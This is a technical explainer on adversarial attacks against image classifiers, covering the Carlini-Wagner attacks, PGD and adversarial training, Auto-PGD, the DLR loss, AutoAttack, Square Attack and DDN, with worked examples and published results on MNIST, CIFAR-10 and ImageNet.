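Projected gradient descent takes a normal step and then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. This can interfere with optimisers that use a running average of earlier steps. When clipping cuts a step short, the average still includes the full step, so it continues to push the pixel out of range.

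Clipped gradient descent lets the variable leave the range and clips only the copy that goes into the loss. If the variable reaches 1.3, the model receives 1, and small changes to the variable don't affect the loss. The derivative is then zero, so the search can get stuck there even if a lower value would be better.

The third method is a change of variables. The function tanh turns any real number into one between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a number between 0 and 1, so the attack can write each pixel of the altered image as

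$$x'_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big),\qquad \delta_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)-x_i$$

and search over $w$, which has no limits. Every $w$ gives a valid image. To start from the original, the attack inverts the formula and sets $w_i=\mathrm{artanh}(2x_i-1)$. A pixel of 0.95 starts at $w_i=1.47$. Raising $w_i$ by 1 brings the pixel to 0.993, and no further increase can take it past 1.

The substitution also changes the gradient. By the chain rule, the attack multiplies the gradient for each pixel by

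$$\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial w_i}=\tfrac12\big(1-\tanh^2 w_i\big)=2x'_i(1-x'_i)$$

This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.095 for a pixel at 0.95. For pure black or white, it is zero and $w_i$ would have to be infinite. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black, so the attack has to avoid starting at these exact values. The code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) does this by moving the starting values very slightly inside the range, so a black pixel starts at a $w_i$ of about −7.60 with a factor of about half a millionth.

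With $f_6$ and random targets, the mean distortion was 3.47 for the tanh substitution, 3.41 for projected descent and 4.11 for clipped descent. Carlini and Wagner built their attack on tanh, although it did no better than projection here. The substitution's main advantage is that it works with any optimiser. They used Adam, which adapts each variable's step size to the recent size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally close examples but took considerably longer.

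### The L2 attack and the search for c

Putting the parts together, the L2 attack looks for the $w$ that solves

$$\min_w\ \big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2+c\,f\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

with

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

When the constant $\kappa$ is 0, this $f$ is the same as $f_6$.

The right $c$ differs from image to image, so the attack finds it by binary search, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success. When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of this search with 10,000 Adam iterations in each. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distortion within 5% of the lowest found with any $c$, and in 98% of cases the distortion was within 30% of the lowest.

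The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows why a large $c$ makes the search give distance little weight. After a move of length $s$, the squared distance pulls the image back with a force of $2s$, while the penalty pushes it forward with a force of $5c$. At the halfway point, $s=0.1$, the pull is 0.2. With $c=0.08$, the push is 0.4, so the distance term still affects the path substantially. With $c=8$, the push is 40, and the pull is only 0.5% of that.

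This is not a problem for a linear classifier, where the direction that lowers the penalty fastest also leads to the closest point on the boundary. On a deep network, that direction may lead to a part of the boundary that is far from the original image. Once the label has changed, the penalty drops to zero and the distance term pulls the image back toward the original, but only as far as the nearby stretch of boundary, so the search settles in a local minimum.

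### Confidence, restarts and rounding

The constant $\kappa$ sets how confident the misclassification must be. With $\kappa=0$, the loss stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest other logit. With $\kappa=5$, it keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 5. In the three-class cat example, that margin would give "dog" a probability of at least 0.987, compared with 0.490 in the altered picture.

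A larger $\kappa$ usually means a larger distortion, so Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa=0$ to measure how close adversarial examples can be to the original inputs. They used larger values to make examples that also fool other models.

The L2 attack can run gradient descent from several random points near the original image to reduce the risk of ending in a poor local minimum. It picks these points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. How much the random starts help is uncertain. In the later experiment that used an exact solver on a very small network, they did little to bring the attack closer to the true minimum.

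The last step is rounding. The optimiser treats brightness as continuous, but an image file stores it as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attack multiplies each value by 255 and rounds it, and the rounding changes it by up to half a brightness step.

Rounding rarely matters for a coarse attack such as FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which changes each value by about 25 brightness steps. The L2 attack makes much finer changes. On CIFAR-10 its average distortion for random targets was 0.33, which is about 1.5 steps per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image. With changes this small, rounding can undo the attack. When it did, Carlini and Wagner repaired the image with a greedy search that changed one pixel at a time. The search never failed. Their success rates count only images that still fool the model after rounding.

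### The L0 attack

The L0 distance jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. The attack avoids differentiating it. It starts with permission to change every pixel and takes that permission away step by step:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributes to the result, by multiplying the size of the change by the size of the loss gradient at that pixel.
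3. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last successful image.

On the two-pixel classifier, the L2 attack first returns the change (−0.12, −0.16). The first pixel removes 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 of the margin and the second removes 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, so the L0 attack freezes the first. The second pixel can then remove the whole margin alone with a change of −0.25. Freezing it too would leave no pixels to change, so the attack ends with an L0 distortion of 1.

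When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient in step 2 and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final L0 distortion was 1.5 times higher. Even with the gradient, the attack may miss the smallest possible set of pixels because it never unfreezes one. It guarantees only that it could not continue from the set it reached.

The published formula for step 2 leaves out the absolute values. A helpful change lowers the loss, which makes the product of gradient and change negative, so choosing the smallest product would freeze the most useful pixel first. Carlini's code uses absolute values. To save time, it also freezes several pixels per round, up to about nine when all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have changed.

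The attack saves further time by starting each round from the previous round's solution (a warm start). It also replaces the binary search for $c$ with a simpler rule, starting $c$ very low and doubling it after each failure.

The main earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) by Papernot and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts with the unchanged image and greedily changes two pixels at a time, choosing the pair that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others.

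### The L∞ attack

The L∞ distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but it is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. When Carlini and Wagner first added the L∞ distance directly to the loss, gradient descent got stuck switching between two poor solutions.

Suppose the attack has changed two pixels by 0.50 and 0.49. In each step, the loss pushes both changes up by 0.01, and the distance term pulls only the larger one down by 0.02. After one step, the changes are 0.49 and 0.50. The second is now larger, so the distance term pulls that one down in the next step, and the changes return to 0.50 and 0.49. The search can repeat this forever without reducing the largest change.

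Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_\delta\ c\,f(x+\delta)+\sum_i\max\big(0,\ |\delta_i|-\tau\big)$$

With $\tau=0.45$, the penalty applies to both pixels in the example, and both changes shrink together. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds an adversarial example in which every change is below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and solves the problem again, starting from the previous solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below $\tau$. The attack chooses $c$ by the same doubling rule as the L0 attack.

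The paper's formula again lacks the absolute value, without which the attack could darken pixels without penalty. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ from 1 to one brightness step takes about 53 reductions of 10%. The version in Hyperion, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, can skip some of these reductions. If the largest absolute change is already below $\tau$, it lowers $\tau$ to that value before reducing $\tau$ further.

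### Comparison with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with JSMA under L0, DeepFool under L2, and FGSM and iterative gradient sign under L∞. Iterative gradient sign takes many small FGSM steps instead of one large one. For both L∞ methods, they searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked, so that each method returned a minimum distortion.

The tests used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, on undefended networks with accuracies of 99.5% and 80%. The table gives mean distortions for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest. Where an attack sometimes failed, the mean covers only its successes, and the success rate is in brackets.

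| Attack | MNIST: easiest | Random | Hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | | | | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, better of two variants | 17 | 45 | 100 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| **L2** | | | | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| **L∞** | | | | | | |
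| Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| FGSM | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The gains are largest under L0, where the Carlini-Wagner attack changed between a half and a sixth as many pixels as JSMA. Under L2, the only earlier attack to compare with is DeepFool, which is untargeted, so the comparison covers only the easiest target. DeepFool's distortion was 5 times larger on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 times larger on MNIST. The MNIST figure is below the 2 to 10 times that Carlini and Wagner state for their L0 and L2 attacks.

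Under L∞, the new attack clearly beat FGSM, which nearly always failed on hard targets. It was only slightly better than iterative gradient sign, and in one case it was worse. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the new attack needed a distortion of 0.0092, while iterative gradient sign needed 0.0078. This contradicts the abstract's claim that Carlini and Wagner's attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones, although the difference is only about a third of one brightness step and hardly matters in practice.

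The CIFAR-10 averages for the easiest target are also pulled down by the roughly 20% of test images that the network already mislabels, since these need no change. The MNIST distances are much smaller than those in the comparison of losses, even though the loss is the same. For random targets, the average was 3.47 there and is 1.76 here. The paper does not explain the gap. It would mostly be accounted for if the earlier figures were squared distances, but the two sets of figures are not comparable either way.

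The third test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Inception v3, a large network from Google. Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images that the network had labelled correctly.

| Attack | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 0.91 | – | – |
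| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| FGSM (L∞) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign (L∞) | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

An L2 distortion of 0.96, spread evenly over the image's 268,203 values, would change each by less than half a brightness step. The L0 attack changed 410 pixels for a random target, about 0.5% of the image, whereas on MNIST it changed 16 pixels, or 2%.

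JSMA is missing from the table because it could not run on ImageNet. It checks every pair of input values, which would have meant about $2^{36}$ combinations at each step. Carlini and Wagner counted this as a failure on every image, so the result reflects the computation JSMA needs and is little evidence of how small its changes would have been.

Carlini and Wagner also state that the L∞ attack can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness step, or 0.0039. The average change for untargeted attacks was about that size, at 0.004, and FGSM achieved the same. The average was 0.006, or about one and a half steps, for random targets and 0.01, or about two and a half steps, for the least likely target. Flipping the lowest bit is therefore often enough to cause some error, but generally not enough to produce a chosen label.

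Another experiment started from a black image and searched for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. When Papernot and colleagues did this with JSMA, people could clearly recognise the resulting 0, 2, 3 and 5. With the new attacks, none of the digits was recognisable. JSMA's recognisable digits had therefore come from a weaker search, and much smaller changes were enough to produce the same classifications.

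### The cost in time

This accuracy takes a lot of computation. The comparison of losses used 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 iterations per image. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 400,000 passes, compared with two for a single FGSM step. Much of this was a precaution, since Adam came within 95% of the best result in its first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Finding the easiest of nine wrong digits to target also requires running the whole attack nine times.

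Carlini and Wagner gave no exact running times because they had optimised only some of the attacks for graphics processors, and parallel processing alone made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster. They estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their sped-up version of JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

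A few minutes is fine for altering one picture and tolerable for a test on 1,000 images, but it is a serious problem for adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on newly computed adversarial examples. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, still treats the Carlini-Wagner attack as the best method for finding small L2 changes, but considers it impractical for such training because it needs too many iterations.

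## How do attacks work when the allowed distortion is fixed in advance?

Each step of a fixed-budget attack only has to raise the loss, and a simple correction afterwards keeps the image within the limit $\varepsilon$. The attack needs no weight $c$ and no search for the smallest distortion. Ten or twenty steps can be enough, so these attacks take little enough computation to run inside training.

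### From iterative gradient sign to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced iterative gradient sign under the name "basic iterative method". It repeats the FGSM step with a small step size $\alpha$ and corrects the image after every step:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves each pixel to the nearest value that is both within $\varepsilon$ of the original pixel and between 0 and 1. Kurakin and his co-authors moved each pixel by one brightness step per iteration. For an $\varepsilon$ of 16 brightness steps, they ran 20 iterations, four more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the allowed region.

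FGSM halved Inception v3's accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, even at the smallest $\varepsilon$ tested. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 32 brightness steps made little further difference. The iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM for every $\varepsilon$ below 48.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start. For L∞, it works like this:

1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
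2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Limit each pixel's total change to $\varepsilon$, then clip to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

An evaluator can run the procedure from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps, a step size of $0.25\varepsilon$ and three restarts, which are typical current settings. Under L2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$, and the projection shrinks any change longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$.

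The two-pixel classifier from earlier, $g(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2.5$, is right when $g$ is positive. Let the image be (0.90, 0.04), with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.08$. The first pixel may then lie between 0.80 and 1. The distortion limit alone would let the second fall to −0.06, but the pixel box stops it at 0. Lowering either pixel raises the loss, so every step subtracts 0.08 from both.

| | Before projection | After projection | Score $g$ |
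|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | – | (0.90, 0.04) | 0.36 |
| Random start | – | (0.93, 0.02) | 0.37 |
| Step 1 | (0.85, −0.06) | (0.85, 0) | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | (0.77, −0.08) | (0.80, 0) | −0.10 |

The box corrects the second pixel in both steps, and the distortion limit corrects the first pixel in step 2, after which the label is wrong.

FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step because this classifier is linear. On a curved loss, it can overshoot the maximum. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel, peaks after a change of 0.05 and falls equally fast on either side. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, FGSM jumps from 0 to 0.1, where the loss is no higher than at the start. An attack that takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one can stop near the peak.

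### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to train models as well as to test them. They wrote the goal of a robust model as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes with an L∞ norm of at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. For each batch, adversarial training runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the images PGD returned.

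Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, supports this second step. If the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the min-max objective. Neither condition holds in practice, because real networks have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and his co-authors relied instead on seeing the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

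A fixed budget suits this loop for two reasons. First, the attack needs little computation, and the amount is known in advance. With 7 attack steps, each weight update takes 8 forward and backward passes instead of 1, while the Carlini-Wagner attack can need many thousands. Second, the attack solves the problem inside the training objective, which is to find the worst loss within $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack doesn't, because it stops as soon as the label changes, which can happen far inside or far outside that limit.

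Using a single FGSM step in the loop would take even less computation. When Mądry and colleagues tried this with a large $\varepsilon$, the network learned to resist only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Single-step training has since improved. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) presents a version that beat two multi-step methods on CIFAR-10 under a 10-step PGD attack, with about a tenth of the training computation.

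### The original evidence for PGD

The inner problem has many local maxima, so PGD could easily miss those with the highest loss. To check, Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The group conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients.

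They then trained one network for MNIST, using 40 PGD steps, and one for CIFAR-10, using 7.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the same number of steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The accuracy of a similar MNIST network without adversarial training fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone, so adversarial training made a very large difference. The group also found that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input.

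In their own results, the choice of starting point still mattered somewhat. On MNIST, a 100-step attack reduced accuracy to 91.8% when run from one starting point and to 89.3% when run from 20.

### Two weaknesses: the step size and the loss

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

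An attack with a fixed step size can repeatedly overshoot the point of highest loss. In the one-pixel example above, the loss peaks at a change of 0.05. With a step of 0.04, an attack that has reached 0.03 moves to 0.07, then back to 0.03, and keeps alternating between the two. A much smaller step avoids this but explores less of the allowed region. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 100 is little evidence of a more thorough attack.

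The trouble with cross-entropy comes from its gradient. With $F_i$ for the probabilities and $Z_i$ for the logits, it is

$$\nabla_x \ell=(F_y-1)\,\nabla_x Z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}F_i\,\nabla_x Z_i$$

When the model is very confident in the true class, $F_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole gradient is tiny. A computer rounds very small numbers to zero. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixel does not move. In exact arithmetic, the tiny gradient would do no harm because its sign would be preserved.

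The cat picture from the first section had logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Multiplying them by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged, but the probability of "dog" becomes about $e^{-1000}$, which standard single-precision arithmetic stores as 0. The computed gradient is then also 0, so PGD leaves the image at its random start. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

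Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD hardly reduced its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant before running the same attack lowered the measured accuracy much further.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's replacement for PGD, chooses the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of iterations. It starts with a large step, $\eta=2\epsilon$, to explore the allowed region, and halves the step when progress slows.

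Each update includes momentum, a share of the previous movement. The attack first takes an ordinary projected step to a point $z$, then mixes that step with the last one:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,\big(z-x^{(k)}\big)+0.25\,\big(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big)$$

The attack decides whether to halve the step only at certain checkpoints. With 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phase is long and later adjustments come more often. APGD halves the step if either of two things is true:

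- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best image found so far. In the one-pixel example, jumping between 0.03 and 0.07 never raises the loss, so the first rule applies. If we ignore momentum, the halved step of 0.02 then lands exactly on the peak.

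Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which a large fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best, probably because it acted like a random search. The table shows the models' average accuracy under APGD and under the PGD version that was most often the strongest. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

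| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR loss | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adjusting the step lowered the average by 1 to 2 percentage points, while replacing cross-entropy lowered it by 4 to 5. The choice of loss therefore mattered more on average, although a poorly chosen fixed step can make a much larger difference. Cinà and colleagues later compared 102 attack implementations, and none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step.

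### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The DLR loss in the table divides the logit margin by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}Z_i-Z_y}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

Here $Z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $Z_{(3)}$ the third largest. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is correct and positive when it is wrong. For the original cat picture, the loss is (1.0 − 2.0)/(2.0 − 0.1) = −0.526. For the altered picture, with logits of 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, it is (1.6 − 1.4)/(1.6 − 0.1) = 0.133.

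Multiplying all logits by a constant $a>0$ keeps them in the same order and multiplies both differences by $a$, which then cancels:

$$\frac{\max_{i\neq y}aZ_i-aZ_y}{aZ_{(1)}-aZ_{(3)}}=\frac{a\,(\max_{i\neq y}Z_i-Z_y)}{a\,(Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)})}=\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)$$

If the cat logits are multiplied by 1,000, the loss is −1,000/1,900, which is still −0.526, and its gradient is also unchanged. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, because the loss contains only differences between logits.

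The targeted version replaces the largest other logit with that of the target class $t$, and changes the denominator:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{Z_t-Z_y}{Z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(Z_{(3)}+Z_{(4)})}$$

With the old denominator, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator differ only in sign. The loss would then stay at −1 and give the attack no direction to follow.

The plain margin loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, but it did worse on some models. In the worst case, the model's accuracy under attack was 21 points higher than with DLR, and the margin loss never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

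More recent work has returned to using all the logits. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticise the margin and DLR losses for ignoring most classes. They keep cross-entropy, but first divide the logits by the current gap between the two largest and multiply them by a factor chosen to minimise rounding errors. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this beat unscaled cross-entropy and the margin and DLR losses.

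In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) got their best results with a loss based on the gap between two probabilities. A similar loss did badly in Carlini and Wagner's tests. But an L∞ fixed-budget attack has no distance term to balance against the loss and uses only the gradient's sign, so a nearly flat loss weakens the attack much less, unless the gradient rounds to zero.

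### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

| Attack | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label within ε | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Each of 9 wrong labels within ε | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change towards each of 9 wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 steps |
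| Square Attack | Any wrong label within ε, without gradients | Up to 5,000 forward passes |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Targeting them one by one usually works better than an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD outperformed five untargeted runs on 35 of 36 models.

Croce and Hein combined the attacks because they fail in different situations. Targeted APGD was most often the strongest, and it never left accuracy more than 12 percentage points higher than the best attack on the same model did. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is useful against randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class after the predicted label changes, so the model is more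 likely to stay wrong across runs. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that approximates the decision boundary by a plane, can still work on some models with masked gradients.

### Square Attack's random search

Square Attack never computes a gradient. It needs only the model's score for each class, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the L∞ version as follows:

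1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, add either $+2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to the whole square.
3. Limit each total change to $\varepsilon$ and clip to valid pixel values.
4. Keep the new image if the true class's lead over the other classes has shrunk. Otherwise, discard it.
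5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the query limit runs out.

The step of $2\varepsilon$ keeps each pixel's change at the limit. Adding $2\varepsilon$ to a change of $-\varepsilon$ makes it $+\varepsilon$, and a change that is already $+\varepsilon$ stays there because it can't go any higher. With AutoAttack's settings on 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images, the squares shrink from 29 pixels wide to 4.

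Squares work well because many image networks process small square patches, and a square covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. On a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, with one sign per colour channel.

Square Attack also exposed a mistaken claim about Mądry's MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues had trained it against L∞ changes but reported that it also kept good accuracy under L2 changes of up to 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such a network at an L2 limit of 2.5. PGD reduced accuracy to 69.2% with one start and 36.0% with 100 starts, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The network had seemed robust to L2 changes almost entirely because PGD failed to find adversarial examples, so the similar losses that Mądry's group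 saw under L∞ did not carry over to L2.

### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, without adjusting it to any of them. In 48 cases it found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 PGD steps.

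The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models, named after the researchers who proposed them. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
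| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

Mądry's model lost only 3 points, and all four attacks gave fairly similar results on it. This supports the claim that PGD had come close to the worst case for that model under L∞. Several later defences with higher reported robustness turned out to be weaker. AutoAttack reduced one from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%.

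On the other four models, at least one attack failed badly. The model by Xiao and colleagues has a discontinuous output, so its gradients are of little use to an attack, and Square Attack did best. AutoAttack's estimate of 18.5% accuracy under attack was still too high. A longer Square Attack run with 10 restarts reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step to reduce the noise. All nine were less accurate under AutoAttack than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

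For one MNIST model, AutoAttack estimated robust accuracy at 93.96%. A certificate proved that the true value was at least 93.32%, so the estimate was at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

AutoAttack is still a standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Its main practical drawback is the computation it requires. Scionis and colleagues measured up to 7,566 queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one, and Xie and colleagues write that running it often takes longer than training the model.

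PGD remains a common first test, but its results can be hard to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by reinforcement learning instead of the usual supervised learning, and their accuracy under PGD rose from about 5% to 56%. The paper's explanation is that gradient-based search has trouble finding good directions on these models, so adversarial examples may still exist.

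## How do later attacks find smaller distortions with fewer steps?

Most of the computation in the Carlini-Wagner attack goes into searching for the penalty weight $c$, because the right value varies widely between images. When Rony ran the attack on MNIST with nine search steps per image, the best values of $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of 65,536. The search took about 54,000 gradient computations per image.

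Shortening the search over $c$ increases the distortion. On ImageNet, the full search gave a mean L2 distortion of 0.47. When Rony limited the attack to 100 gradient steps per image, the mean was 0.99 with all the steps on one value of $c$, and 1.58 with 25 steps on each of four values. Later attacks avoid this problem by looking for the smallest distortion in a single run.

### DDN: separating direction from distance

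Rony's Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) covers only L2. It drops the penalty and keeps the altered image at a distance $\varepsilon$ from the original, which it adjusts after every step:

1. Scale the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to length $\alpha$ and add it to the current change.
2. Multiply $\varepsilon$ by 0.95 if the current image already fools the model, and by 1.05 if it does not.
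3. Stretch or shrink the new change to length $\varepsilon$, then clip to valid pixel values.

The gradient therefore affects only the direction of the change. The gradient's length, which can grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack, has no effect.

For an example with a curved boundary, take an image with two black pixels and a classifier that is right while

$$g(x)=1.6-x_1-0.5x_2-x_2^2$$

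is positive. In Rony's settings, $\varepsilon$ starts at 1, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. In a run of 100 steps, $\alpha$ is still almost 1 after the first five, which go like this:

| Step | Distance ε | Altered image | Score $g$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 1.60 | Right |
| 1 | 1.050 | (0.94, 0.47) | 0.21 | Right |
| 2 | 1.103 | (0.84, 0.72) | −0.11 | Wrong |
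| 3 | 1.047 | (0.66, 0.81) | −0.13 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.995 | (0.53, 0.84) | −0.06 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.945 | (0.45, 0.83) | 0.04 | Right |

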